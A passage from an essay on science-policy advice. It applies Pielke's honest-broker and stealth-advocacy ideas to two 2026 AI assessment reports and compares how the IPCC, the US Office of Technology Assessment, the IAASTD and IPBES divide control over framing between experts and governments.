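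The appropriate role depends on the dispute. Pielke asks readers to imagine 50 people in an auditorium who hear that a tornado is coming. They all want to survive, so facts about where and when it will strike can settle whether to go down to the basement. If the same people have to decide whether to allow abortion in their community, no amount of new information will make them agree. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (Dotson, 2022) summarises Pielke's view that scientists can choose between advocacy and honest brokering when the facts are uncertain and people disagree about values. Advocates reduce the scope of choice, and honest brokers expand it. Much of AI policy combines uncertain facts with disputed values, so Pielke would probably not expect AI assessors to resolve much by sticking to the facts.

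In *Stealth Issue Advocacy*, Pielke (2010) objects to scientists who claim to be focusing on science but use its authority to hide a political agenda they are trying to advance. He has no objection to scientists who advocate a policy openly. Once people notice the hidden agenda, they may dismiss scientific advice as just more politics and miss what they could have learned from it.

### Preference, influence and concealment

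Critics who accuse a writer of stealth advocacy are claiming that the writer prefers a policy, tries to move readers towards it, and hides this. Often they show only that a report influences its readers, which is not enough. If someone warns 50 people of a tornado, they go to the basement because they already want to survive, and nobody would call the warning stealth advocacy.

Findings can also strengthen the case for a policy that their authors dislike. To show advocacy, a critic needs some sign that the authors would have written differently if the same evidence had favoured a policy they oppose. One sign would be that they describe the drawbacks of options they dislike more fully than the drawbacks of options they like.

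One of Pielke's own examples does not meet this standard. In 2010 Jane Lubchenco, who ran the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, told reporters that climate change was already happening and that there was an organised effort to confuse people about it. She added that her agency's role was to inform people, not to convince them of something. Pielke replied that of course she wanted to convince people of something, and he was surely right. But in the remarks he quotes, she wants to convince them that the climate is changing, and she doesn't mention a policy. She may well have favoured one, but wanting people to believe a true statement is not enough to make her a stealth advocate, since science teachers want that too.

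### A test for sentences

Readers can't see what authors privately want, but they can check what each sentence does. The engineer whom parents asked about the road outside their school could have written any of these:

| Type of sentence | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | States what is, or probably is, the case | "Most of the collisions happened at the crossing." |
| Conditional finding | States which option would serve a goal, and leaves the goal to the reader | "If you want fewer injuries, moving the crossing would do more than a speed camera." |
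| Evaluation | Judges something against a standard | "The crossing is unacceptably dangerous." |
| Directive | Tells someone to act | "The council should move the crossing." |

A reader applying the test first looks for an instruction to policymakers. If there isn't one, the reader looks for words such as "balanced" or "promising", which make sense only against some standard. If there are none of those either, a sentence that connects an option to a goal is a conditional finding, and any other sentence is a plain finding.

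Wording can make advocacy look like description, or description look like advocacy. In its section on chatbots that flatter their users, the United Nations panel writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". This sounds like a directive, even without the word "should". But it could also be a claim about companies, that they won't develop safer systems unless the law gives them a reason to. One way to tell these readings apart is to ask whether an opponent of the policy could accept them. A libertarian could agree that companies won't act without legal pressure and still oppose that pressure, but could not agree that governments should apply it.

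### Passages from the two reports

The test gives mixed results for the passages that look most like advice:

| Passage | Authors | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Layering several approaches "offers more robust risk management" | Bengio and colleagues | Conditional finding |
| A proposed Global Fund on AI "may help" | United Nations | Conditional finding, with no comparison |
| "A balanced approach" to governance would combine binding law with voluntary measures | United Nations | Evaluation |
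| A UN-based platform for dialogue is "one promising option" | United Nations | Evaluation |
| Liability rules "need to account for attribution and operational control" | United Nations | Directive |
| The "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating systems | United Nations | Directive |

The passage on layering is a heading in the executive summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The idea, also called defence-in-depth, is that one safeguard can catch what another misses. Suppose three filters each miss one in ten harmful requests. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, a single filter lets through 100. All three together let through one if their failures are unrelated, but still 100 if the same trick gets past them all. Bengio and colleagues therefore define the layers as independent. Their heading doesn't state the goal of preventing harm, but almost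 everyone shares it. A company that cares more about cost could accept the claim and still use one filter.

Even so, some readers took the report as advice. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank, wrote in *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026) that the report "recommends layering multiple approaches", and some press coverage of the launch used the same verb. IISD added that the report "calls for" strengthening critical infrastructure, although Bengio and colleagues had written only that measures to make society more resilient "include" this. The law blog Inside Privacy concluded the opposite, writing in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) that the report made no specific policy recommendations.

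Inside Privacy was right by the sentence test, but IISD's mistake is understandable. When experts tell officials that an approach is "more robust", most officials will assume the experts favour it. The heading also doesn't specify what layering is more robust than. The text supports the claim that several safeguards are better than one, but it doesn't compare layering with keeping a dangerous model off the market, which might be more robust still.

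The passage on the Global Fund comes at the end of a discussion of countries that depend on foreign AI. The United Nations panel suggests that developing AI now takes so much money, data and computing power that coalitions of countries may have to pool them. It adds that financing from several sources, including the fund, may help. The word "may" makes this almost impossible to dispute, but the panel cites no evidence for it, names no other fund, and doesn't compare this one with, say, loans from development banks. The fund was Secretary-General Guterres's idea, and he promised at the launch to set out proposals soon for helping countries build their capacity. A suspicious reader might therefore think the panel was doing him a favour. But the panel identifies the fund as his proposal in the same sentence, so readers can discount the suggestion accordingly.

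The passage on a UN-based platform gives more cause for concern. The panel describes the existing venues for such dialogue, including the AI summits and the standards bodies, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It singles out a UN platform as promising because it could be continuous and open to every country. These are real advantages, but the panel doesn't consider whether the summits could gain them too, for example by setting up a permanent secretariat. It also doesn't mention any disadvantage of the UN, such as the difficulty of getting nearly 200 governments to agree. Because the panel is itself a UN body, it should expect some scepticism when the only solution it calls promising is a UN one.

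The phrase "a balanced approach" seems harmless because few people want an unbalanced one, but it implies that a government is unbalanced if it wants only voluntary standards or considers them worthless. The United Nations panel also lists the effectiveness of governance instruments among the subjects on which evidence is still thin, so it can hardly know that a mixture works best. A conditional finding would have been safer, for instance that a government that wants some rules it can enforce and others it can change quickly might combine laws with technical standards.

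The directives are harder to reconcile with a promise not to prescribe. The panel writes that AI agents represent a change that "demands action". It wants liability rules and other frameworks to ensure that society does not "build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, this is one of the most sweeping policies in either report. Given the panel's warnings of catastrophe, a strict reader could conclude that developers should stop building their most advanced systems. The panel probably didn't mean that, but it doesn't specify what it meant.

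The report's "most urgent governance shift" concerns manipulation. The panel wants governments to regulate how AI systems target and persuade people, not just the individual posts they produce. At the launch, co-chair Maria Ressa called this the report's "strongest directional claim". The panel has evidence that additional training can make a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and that false claims proved as persuasive as true ones. These findings support the view that design matters, but they do not establish that regulating design is more urgent than every other change to AI governance, or that it is worth the risk to free speech.

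The UN panel therefore does prescribe policy in places, but it does so openly, and one of its leaders drew reporters' attention to the clearest case. Pielke could reply that calling the report non-prescriptive conceals the advocacy. A simpler explanation is that 40 people with different writing habits produced the report in what Ressa says was about a month and a half, and nobody removed every "need to". If so, the panel mislabeled some of its sentences, which is a smaller fault than stealth advocacy and easier to correct.

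### Responses on and off the list

A report could pass the sentence test on every page and still steer governments by leaving out policies. Both reports describe testing, incident reporting and ways to monitor AI after release. The UN panel adds investment in computing power and talent, AI literacy, and checks on how systems affect children and human rights. The Safety Report goes into more detail about what developers can do, such as removing dangerous material from training data, filtering harmful requests and releasing models in stages. Four more drastic or contested responses get uneven treatment:

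| Response | United Nations | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Not releasing a model | Reports that developers withhold some models under their own risk thresholds | Describe company rules against releasing high-risk models |
| Pausing development | Not mentioned | Describe company rules for halting work on a dangerous model |
| Liability | Wants the rules to cover AI agents, without specifying who should pay | Raise it as a question for policymakers, but not in their tables of risk management practices |
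| Public ownership | Suggested for AI in agriculture, as "shared public infrastructure", but not for leading AI developers | Not in their tables of risk management practices |

The Safety Report's chapter on risk management mostly describes halts to AI development that companies would impose on themselves. OpenAI's framework, for example, would halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until its safeguards met a higher standard. Meta's would keep a high-risk model unreleased and stop work on a critical one. The report notes that there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. It also has a short entry on "red lines", which covers legal prohibitions and the difficulty of agreeing on and enforcing them. But a minister who consults these tables will learn much more about voluntary halts than about halts imposed by law or treaty.

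There is a good reason for this. The chapter is presented as a description of current approaches, with a caution that its tables are not exhaustive. Companies do most of the risk management, so they feature heavily in any description of it. But a report that describes current practice will favour policies that somebody has already adopted.

Sometimes the best option doesn't exist until someone develops it. Dotson gives the example of the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute, which works with companies to find cheaper and less toxic substitutes for the chemicals they use. Before that work, a list of available policies might have contained little besides bans, fees and leaving companies alone. An AI report could likewise leave out options that no one has developed yet, even if it described every existing measure fairly.

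Omissions are also poor evidence of what authors want. In 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, and in 2025 he signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. If he had used the UN report to promote his own policies, it would probably have mentioned a pause, but it doesn't. Either he kept his preference out of the text or the other members did. Either way, the omission helps people who oppose a pause, so a report can favour a policy that its co-chair rejects without anyone intending it.

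### What chairs and sponsors say at the launch

Journalists at the UN report's launch on 1 July 2026 kept asking for recommendations, which the report was not supposed to contain. According to the automatic transcript of the briefing, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations were not the panel's role and that making them would politicise its work. Ressa admitted that this might "sound like a cop-out", but argued that omitting recommendations made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

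The two co-chairs described their task differently. Bengio spoke of "laying out the facts" and wanted to keep truth cleanly separate from preferences, because mixing them distorts the truth. His view is close to Pielke's science arbiter. Ressa told reporters that the panel gives "the evidence and the options", which is what an honest broker does. UN News also announced the report as evidence and options. Critics can fairly expect a panel that offers options to justify leaving some out, whereas one that lays out only facts has no obligation to list policies at all.

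When Guterres told governments not to wait, he was openly acting as an issue advocate. His "single lesson" from the report was that people and governments will have less say the longer AI advances without shared rules. He is not a member of the panel, and he left before the questions out of respect for its independence. The panel leaves the evidence dilemma open, but Guterres went beyond its findings and resolved it in favour of acting now, a political judgement that a Secretary-General is free to make.

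The co-chairs found it harder to stay neutral on policy. Bengio argued that no country in the Global South could manage the concentration of AI on its own, and said he would let his listeners draw their own conclusions about the alternatives. A Reuters reporter then suggested that a broader initiative would be necessary. "I didn't say it, but yeah," Bengio answered. When another journalist asked how to fill the gaps in the evidence, he said this was a request for a recommendation, then explained why more money should go to research outside the companies. When asked about urgency, Ressa listed independent testing, national safety institutes and incident reporting, and added that scientists were now "pushing that transparency".

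Bengio had faced the same difficulty with the Safety Report in February. In an interview for *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), published by the AI news site Transformer, he said that AI was advancing faster than methods for managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Then, speaking as a researcher and not as chair, he argued that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement, as they did with nuclear weapons. Transformer told its readers when he changed roles, but many of them will probably remember only that the chair of the Safety Report wants an agreement.

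These remarks don't change the status of either text. A finding about cyberattacks doesn't become a recommendation just because one of its authors favours a treaty. On the charge of stealth advocacy, the remarks confirm that the chairs have policy preferences but make it hard to argue that the chairs hide them. Bengio told the briefing that he and Ressa were both active in policy discussions outside the UN. A reader who knows this can look for traces of their views in the reports. The greater risk is that officials will hear about a report only from its launch, where the same person presents findings and opinions within a few minutes. Experiments have tested whether scientists lose trust when they advocate policies, but an official may trust the chair completely and still mistake an opinion for a finding.

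### The complaint that neutrality hides ownership

Some critics think the UN report isn't political enough. After the launch, the Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation that works mainly in Asia, published its *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel*. The foundation complains that the report "reeks of neutrality" and takes a hands-off approach "that would eclipse Pontius Pilate". In its view, the panel documents how a few companies have accumulated wealth and power through AI, but avoids the obvious conclusion that the problem is who owns the technology.

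The foundation makes two main arguments. The first is that the panel's habit of comparing countries makes it hard to see the division between workers and shareholders. A call centre worker in Manila and a customer service agent in London who lose their jobs to the same AI model, it argues, have more in common with each other than either has with the shareholders of the company that made the model. It thinks the Global Fund would only hide this division further. The second argument is that a company that earns money by keeping people talking has no internal reason to stop its chatbots from encouraging dependence, so the foundation expects the harm to continue "until the profit incentive itself is removed".

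Part of this is unfair to the panel. The foundation says the report is "frightened" of the word ownership, but the United Nations panel does use it. The panel asks who "owns the stack", meaning the chips, computing power and models that AI depends on, and writes that more inclusive AI requires changes in who "develops, defines, owns, and governs" it. It reports that private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025, and says AI may widen the gap between capital and labour. The foundation also accuses the panel of suggesting age checks and restricted features for children, but the panel was describing the debate in rich countries, and went on to argue against a total ban on minors using generative AI. The foundation mistook a description for a proposal, much as IISD did with the Safety Report.

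The foundation has a stronger case about the responses. The panel lists computing infrastructure, talent programmes, local applications and stronger government institutions as ways to address the AI divide. Nearly all of these would help countries catch up, but none would change who owns the leading companies. The panel asks who captures the gains from AI, but the report doesn't compare options such as taxes on capital, public stakes in AI companies and stricter competition law. Readers who see private ownership as the main problem will find plenty of evidence for their view in the report, but almost no policies that would address it.

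The panel could have fixed this without taking the foundation's side. It could have written a conditional finding that lists, for any government that wants the income from AI to be spread more widely, the policies people have proposed and the evidence for and against each. The foundation goes further and calls on the panel to name ownership and the business model of large technology companies as its "central finding". But deciding which of dozens of findings is central is a value judgment, and people who care most about biological weapons or child safety would decide differently.

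The claim about profit also needs evidence that the foundation doesn't provide. A state broadcaster or a charity might want people to spend as long as possible with its chatbot, to justify its budget. A profitable company might stop encouraging dependence if it had to pay for the harm. Researchers could test the claim by comparing chatbots with different owners and under different laws. Until they do, the panel is right not to present abolishing the profit motive as a scientific conclusion, though it could have mentioned that some people propose it.

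### Who writes the honest broker's list?

Pielke would presumably want the panel to act as an honest broker and include such options. His critics doubt that anyone can play this role. Bruce Smith, reviewing the book in *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* (Issues in Science and Technology), concludes that an adviser with no interests, agenda or prior values would be "a unicorn". Somebody has to choose which options to list. Even an adviser who describes every restaurant in town must decide whether a burger van counts as one and whether to start with prices or hygiene ratings.

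The review in American Scientist argues that collecting and organising information already involves values, so an adviser can't first gather neutral facts and then attach a wide range of policies to them. It also argues that more options aren't always better. In 1984 a British commission led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed allowing scientists to experiment on human embryos for up to 14 days. This limit reduced the options, but it gave people with very different moral views a rule that most could accept. An honest broker who kept every option open might have prolonged the dispute.

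Something similar could happen with AI. If governments were close to agreeing on one modest measure, such as reporting serious incidents to each other, a report that gave equal space to 20 rival proposals might make agreement less likely. This suggests that presenting more options is itself a policy choice about how decisions get made, and that it tends to help people who are in no hurry to act. It doesn't follow that scientists should hide the rival proposals.

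Critics also have reason to suspect that people use the label "stealth advocate" selectively. Pielke applied it to Lubchenco and the IPCC, and he criticised climate scientists for embracing the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, too enthusiastically. He also criticised the environmental scientist John Holdren for calling it a scientific duty to expose errors by Bjørn Lomborg, a well-known critic of climate policy. All these targets supported action on climate change. His examples are not all on one side, since his book also criticises the use of intelligence before the Iraq war. But the label is easy to abuse, because nobody can see a hidden agenda directly and people most easily imagine one in their opponents. Anyone who applies it to the UN panel's wish to regulate persuasive AI should also be willing to apply it to a company-funded report that finds voluntary standards sufficient.

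Pielke has a partial answer to the unicorn objection. He regards honest brokering as a job for organisations more than for individuals, and recommends committees whose members hold different views, so that each can notice options the others have overlooked. Smith responds that the IPCC is already such a committee, and Pielke still accuses it of stealth advocacy. Committee members can share a blind spot, especially if the same governments or institutions choose them all. Another complaint was that scholars had long known about the flaws in the simple view that science comes first and policy follows. Pielke answered that practising scientists still fight political battles as if that view were true.

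He criticizes the IPCC for slipping assumptions that favor particular policies into an analysis it presents as purely scientific. As Dotson describes the scheme, an honest broker on climate has to lay out a variety of options, including ways to adapt to warming as well as ways to prevent it. The US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, which gave legislators lists of options without choosing among them, came closer to this than the IPCC does. On this view, a panel becomes more neutral by describing more policies, including ones its members dislike, rather than by avoiding policy.

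Some of Pielke's critics would abandon neutrality and have advisers be honest about whose side they are on. Dotson prefers the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea of the "thoughtful partisan", who accepts that all analysis serves somebody but uses their own to find solutions that opponents can tolerate. Issues in Science and Technology offers some support from practice. At a conference in 2003, Smith asked two senior staff members of a congressional science committee, a Republican and a Democrat, whom they would turn to for scientific advice. Both chose their favourite lobbyist. They explained that lobbyists know the subject and answer quickly, and that one who gave them false information would be ruined.

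That works when legislators can call a lobbyist from the other side the next day. Many governments that read the UN report can't, because they have few AI experts and nobody lobbies them with rival analyses. They need a single document that covers the main positions. No list will be complete, but the panel could adopt a rule for what to include, such as any response that a government or a substantial group of experts has seriously proposed. A pause in AI development and public ownership would both qualify, and the panel would have to set out the evidence against each as carefully as the evidence in favour.

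## Who controls the framing: authors, reviewers and governments

Even with such a rule, someone would have to decide which proposals count as serious. In an international assessment, that could be the experts who write the text, the reviewers who comment on drafts, or the governments that asked for it. Older assessment bodies have divided this power in different ways, and the AI bodies can probably expect disputes like theirs.

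### How governments approve a climate report

The IPCC gives governments most control at the beginning and end of an assessment. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Processes*, bring together several studies of how this works. Officials, academics and observers meet to draft an outline with chapter titles and a few bullet points, which governments must approve before anyone starts writing. Governments discuss how different audiences might read its terms, and some try to keep subjects out. Oil-producing countries, for instance, have at times opposed the term "fossil fuel".

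The authors then work on their own. Experts review their first draft, and experts and governments review the second. According to *Reports* (2022), a chapter on the panel's publications, governments only "accept" the full report, without going through it in detail, but they have to approve the roughly 30-page Summary for Policymakers line by line.

Approval usually takes a week. Staff project the draft onto a screen, and delegates discuss it one sentence at a time. The authors judge whether each proposed change still matches the underlying chapter. If delegates can't agree, the chair sends them to a "huddle" at the back of the room or to a formal contact group. A sentence passes once nobody objects to it. A government that still disagrees can explain its view in a footnote, though few want to be named in one. Delegates can also agree to delete the sentence.

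Governments can delete a claim from a summary much more easily than they can insert one the authors reject, because inserting it would expose the panel to severe criticism. The authors' main defence against deletions is to threaten to leave. This worked in 2014, when governments were close to cutting a paragraph on climate justice. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalls that the threat made delegates "suddenly more cooperative". A summary's omissions therefore reflect governments' wishes more than its contents do.

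Many of the changes governments request are harmless or make the text clearer. In 2021 Saudi Arabia objected to the statement that humans had "unequivocally" warmed the climate system. The compromise kept "unequivocally" but replaced "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land", which is narrower but just as firm. Governments also find it harder to dispute a text they have approved. One of the 18 IPCC experts interviewed for *Science for transformative change* (2024) described the governments' agreement as somewhere between "remarkable" and "miraculous".

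Approval also gives a say to some countries that lack one among the authors. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, found that the United States, Germany and Britain supplied 34 per cent of the people who drafted the summaries in the fifth and sixth assessments. Hughes sees the approval session as the place where developing countries can contest a framing that comes mostly from richer ones. But not all of them have the staff to do so. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of the sessions Hughes examined, 104 typically sent a single delegate, who cannot sit in two contact groups at once. In the sixth assessment, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 per cent of the recorded interventions.

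### The figures that governments removed in 2014

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on limiting climate change. According to the Center for American Progress, the draft sorted countries into four income groups. This was sensitive because the 1992 climate convention divided countries differently. It had an annex listing the developed countries, under which they were expected to act first, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for them. By 2014, governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. Income groups would separate China from much poorer countries and make it look more like a country that should accept a target.

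A contact group met over three days but could not agree. Governments then deleted four figures and all the related text, and the approved summary gave emissions only as global totals, according to RenewEconomy.

Howard (2014), in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*, writes that the political scientist David Victor, one of the report's authors, named Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia among the objectors. The IPCC's official record of the session (2014) lists 13 delegations with reservations about the income groups, including India, Egypt and the Maldives, but not Brazil or China. The lists probably differ because the recorded reservations concerned the full report, which kept the groups.

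The countries that objected had an interest at stake, but they also questioned the method. According to Third World Resurgence, Malaysia and the Philippines questioned the authors' decision to keep each country in one income category from 1970 to 2010, and Saudi Arabia argued that permanent groups could distort the results because some countries move between income levels and others don't.

Suppose two equally poor countries each emitted 10 units in 1970. By 2010, one had industrialised and emitted 40, while the other still emitted 10. If the authors group the countries by their 2010 income, emissions quadrupled in the middle-income group and did not grow in the low-income group. If they group them by their 1970 income, emissions from low-income countries rose from 20 to 50 in total. Both statements are true, but the first makes the newly industrialised country look responsible for the rise,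 while the second makes the rise look like a normal part of escaping poverty.

Governments also disagreed about which years of emissions to emphasise. China complained that the draft highlighted emissions from 2000 to 2010 and neglected each country's cumulative and per-person emissions. Hughes attributes to the developed countries' side an objection to a sentence about their historical responsibility, on the grounds that developing countries had produced 48 per cent of all emissions since 1850. Each side could say it was only asking for accuracy. Bolivia's delegate was more candid, saying that the income groups might be appropriate for scientific results but not for making policy, according to the Third World Network.

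In July 2014 the journal *Science* published three papers by report authors, who disagreed about what had gone wrong. In *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries*, Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi defended the income groups, arguing that income growth was the factor most closely associated with emissions growth and that the deletions removed other useful information, such as how trade affects emissions. Victor told Howard that scientists and diplomats should ideally be further apart, but that he couldn't imagine governments agreeing to this.

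In *Political implications of data presentation*, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014) thought it was too simple to blame government overreach. They wanted to keep the approval process because it gives governments a stake in the summary, and they expected more and earlier discussion between authors and governments to prevent such disputes.

*Mapmakers and Navigators, Facts and Values*, by Jan Minx and Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, argues that scientists should map the routes to different climate goals and policymakers should choose between them. Edenhofer denied that the result had become a summary "by policymakers", according to the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014). He thought the real difficulty was that facts and values are entangled, which no change of procedure would solve. He and Minx wanted future reports to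 include different perspectives on policy questions and to examine how past policies had worked.

Victor doubted that earlier discussions would have helped, because almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts had hinted at the coming fight. But Hughes found that large emitters had resisted any analysis of country categories when governments approved the outline, years before Berlin, and that several governments raised it again when they reviewed the final draft. Earlier talks might therefore have produced a better set of figures, but they would not have removed the main obstacle, which was that governments expected negotiators to use whatever the summary contained.

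The economist Robert Stavins had a similar experience with the section on international cooperation. He wrote that governments deleted almost 75 per cent of it because they would approve only text that made none of them uncomfortable. The complaint about method does not apply in this case, so his frustration is easier to share.

The objectors were right that the authors' use of income groups was a framing choice, but deletion was a poor remedy. The authors could have shown the same emissions by income, by region and by the convention's own categories. Governments instead left readers of the summary with no breakdown. The deletion didn't suppress the figures either, since the full report kept the material and *Science* published the missing charts.

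### Framing choices that governments did not vote on

Delegates examine the sentences in a summary, but some of the framing comes from the computer models behind them. The 2014 report relied on burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide largely because of such models.

The models calculate the cheapest way to meet a climate target over a whole century. If only the total in 2100 matters, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide in 50 years makes up for emitting one now. Suppose the removal will cost $200, while avoiding the emission today would cost $50. Economists discount future costs, which means they count them as smaller than present ones. At 5 per cent a year, $200 in 50 years counts as about $17 today, so the cheaper option in the model is to emit now and remove later. At 1 per cent, it counts as about $122, so cutting emissions today is cheaper.

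The choice between 1 and 5 per cent depends partly on how much people today owe to people in 2064, which is an ethical question. The modellers answer it before the IPCC's authors read their papers, and long before a delegate sees the summary. The modellers also have to assume that the technique will work on a vast scale and that people will accept it.

The researchers Oliver Geden and Kevin Anderson accused the modellers of telling policymakers what they wanted to hear, namely that they could still meet their targets despite having done so little. In De Pryck and Hulme's collection, the geographer Martin Mahony describes how such scenarios can be partly self-fulfilling, for instance by directing funding to the technology. Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen argue that the IPCC sees itself as mapping the policy options but has also narrowed them. Governments can choose among the options it shows,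 but it leaves out more radical ones that the models don't favour.

The modellers have a reasonable defence. Governments had chosen the temperature target and wanted to know how to reach it. Scenarios without carbon removal would have required much steeper emissions cuts, or shown that the target could not be met, and that would have influenced policy too. Including carbon removal left governments more options. The criticism is strongest where readers could not tell that a scenario depended on an unproven technology.

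Governments can also shape the research by asking for a particular report. When they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5 °C of warming. According to *Reports*, the request surprised scientists, who had done little work on that target. The IPCC called for new studies and set a deadline for publishing them. The shortage of research and the narrow question then limited which routes the report could describe.

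More recent criticism concerns who benefits. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures* (2025) argues that the pathways in the sixth assessment lead to "unacceptable futures", in which large inequalities in income, consumption and energy use never end. "Unacceptable" is a value judgement, but modellers can check whether the pathways contain these lasting inequalities. If every pathway assumes that poor countries will stay much poorer than rich ones, a government can't use the pathways to find out what a more equal world would require.

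### Why Congress's technology office gave options

At the US Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972, politicians by contrast did not negotiate the wording of reports. Congressional committees requested studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties, decided which to carry out. The office's staff wrote each report and convened a panel of outside experts and interested parties, who commented on drafts but did not have to endorse the result. The board could refuse to release a report.

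The reports gave the advantages and drawbacks of each option. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber explains the office's reluctance to recommend one as a survival strategy. Unlike an agency that works for a president and can take the president's side, the office worked for both parties and dozens of committees, which often wanted opposite things. Any recommendation would have angered some of the people who paid for it, while a list of options gave both sides something to use. In the office's early years, some Republicans had suspected it of serving Senator Edward Kennedy and other Democrats.

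The office could still be blunt about facts. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Carter concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defence was so unlikely that it should not be the basis of public expectations or national policy. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw it, but outside reviewers supported the paper and the office refused. Carter's conclusion comes close to a recommendation, yet the office stayed open for more than a decade afterwards.

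Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in September 1995. Republicans had won both houses in 1994 and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress itself. The office cost about $22 million a year, very little by federal standards, but closing it was a visible way to keep the promise. Critics also said that its studies took too long and duplicated other agencies' work. Some Republicans, led by Representative Amo Houghton, tried unsuccessfully to save it.

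The office probably lasted 23 years partly because of its restraint. But a list of options rarely wins votes, so few members of Congress had a strong reason to defend the office. A more partisan office might have had more passionate defenders, but it might also have closed the first time the other party won.

### The agricultural assessment that companies left

The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) tried to share control more widely. The World Bank and the UN's food agency began planning it in 2002, and about 400 experts wrote it. The bureau that oversaw the work included companies, environmental groups and farmers' organisations as well as governments. Like the IPCC, the assessment described itself as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, and it offered "options for action".

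The dispute was mainly about the assessment's question, which was how agricultural knowledge could reduce hunger and poverty, improve rural livelihoods and support fair and sustainable development. That question gave small farmers, local knowledge and access to land a central place, and made genetically modified crops one option among many. If the bureau had asked how to grow the most food per hectare, the seed companies' products would have played a much larger part.

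Monsanto and Syngenta withdrew from the assessment before governments met in Johannesburg in April 2008 to approve the summaries. The industry complained that the drafts did not reflect its views and gave too little weight to the benefits of biotechnology. Governments were also divided. The assessment emphasised that farming is "multifunctional", meaning that it provides jobs, landscapes and cultural traditions as well as food. Major food-exporting countries tend to distrust this word because others have used it to justify subsidising their own farmers. Nearly 60 governments approved the assessment, but Australia, Canada and the United States did not fully approve it. Canada called it a valuable contribution but wanted a more balanced analysis of some of its claims.

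Neither these withdrawals nor the approval of most governments shows whether the assessment was fair. A seed company has reason to leave a process that will hurt its sales, whether or not the findings are accurate, and many of the governments that approved the assessment had less to lose. But leaving also hurt the companies, because the remaining authors could then write without them.

Ian Scoones, who studied the IAASTD for *The Politics of Global Assessments* (2009), argues that assessment bodies should discuss the politics of knowledge openly instead of hoping that a broad consensus will remove it. The IAASTD's experience supports this, because it invited opponents to take part but asked them to answer a question that one side considered loaded.

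### Two names for what nature does for people

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012. Its procedure is much like the IPCC's, including line-by-line approval of summaries. Its worst dispute over framing was about the term "ecosystem services", which is in its own name.

"Ecosystem services" are the benefits people get from nature, such as clean water or the pollination of crops. The term makes it natural to ask what a service is worth and who should pay for it. Bolivia and others objected to treating nature as something to buy and sell. The framework that governments approved in 2013 therefore put terms from several vocabularies side by side, such as "ecosystem goods and services" with "nature's gifts", and "biodiversity and ecosystems" with "Mother Earth".

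In a 2018 *Science* paper, *Assessing Nature's Contributions to People*, the ecologist Sandra Díaz and colleagues presented "nature's contributions to people", a new term IPBES had begun to use. They argued that research on ecosystem services had relied too heavily on ecology and economics and had made little room for the social sciences or Indigenous knowledge. The new term also covers harms, such as the spread of disease by wild animals. Several leading researchers on ecosystem services objected that their concept already covered cultural values, and that a new label would confuse governments that had only just learned the old one.

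The terms "services" and "contributions" allow the same policies, but each makes different ones easier to think of. Suppose a forest filters a city's drinking water and is also sacred to the people who live there. An official who thinks in terms of services might work out what a filtration plant would cost and pay the forest's owner part of that sum to leave the trees standing. An official who thinks in terms of contributions might be quicker to ask the inhabitants what the forest means to them and to protect their right to the land.

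The change in wording probably affected the findings less than it affected who was willing to take part. In 2019 IPBES reported that 14 of the 18 kinds of contribution it had assessed had declined since 1970, and they would have declined just as much if it had called them services. IPBES had the same kind of conflict as the IAASTD, between people who saw nature or farming mainly in economic terms and people who did not, but no large group walked out. One likely reason is that its framework included both sides' terms.

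### Where the AI bodies stand

Neither of the AI bodies lets governments approve its wording, so experts make the final decisions about the text.

| Body | Who sets the questions | Who writes | Who has the last word on the text | Main breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments approve the outline | Experts | Governments and authors together, for the summary | Deleted figures in 2014 |
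| IPBES | Governments | Experts | Governments and authors together, for the summary | Dispute over "ecosystem services" |
| IAASTD | A bureau of governments, companies and other groups | Experts | Governments and authors together, for the summaries | Companies left, three governments held back |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Committees of Congress and a bipartisan board | Staff | Staff, though the board could block release | Congress closed it in 1995 |
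| International AI Safety Report | The chair and writers, within a broad mandate | Experts | The chair and writers | The United States did not back the 2026 edition |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, then the members | Members, with help from UN University staff | The members, by broad consensus | The United States voted against its appointment |

The Safety Report treats wording much as the Office of Technology Assessment did. Governments can object to a draft but can't delete a figure, so a dissatisfied government can do little except withhold its name from the report.

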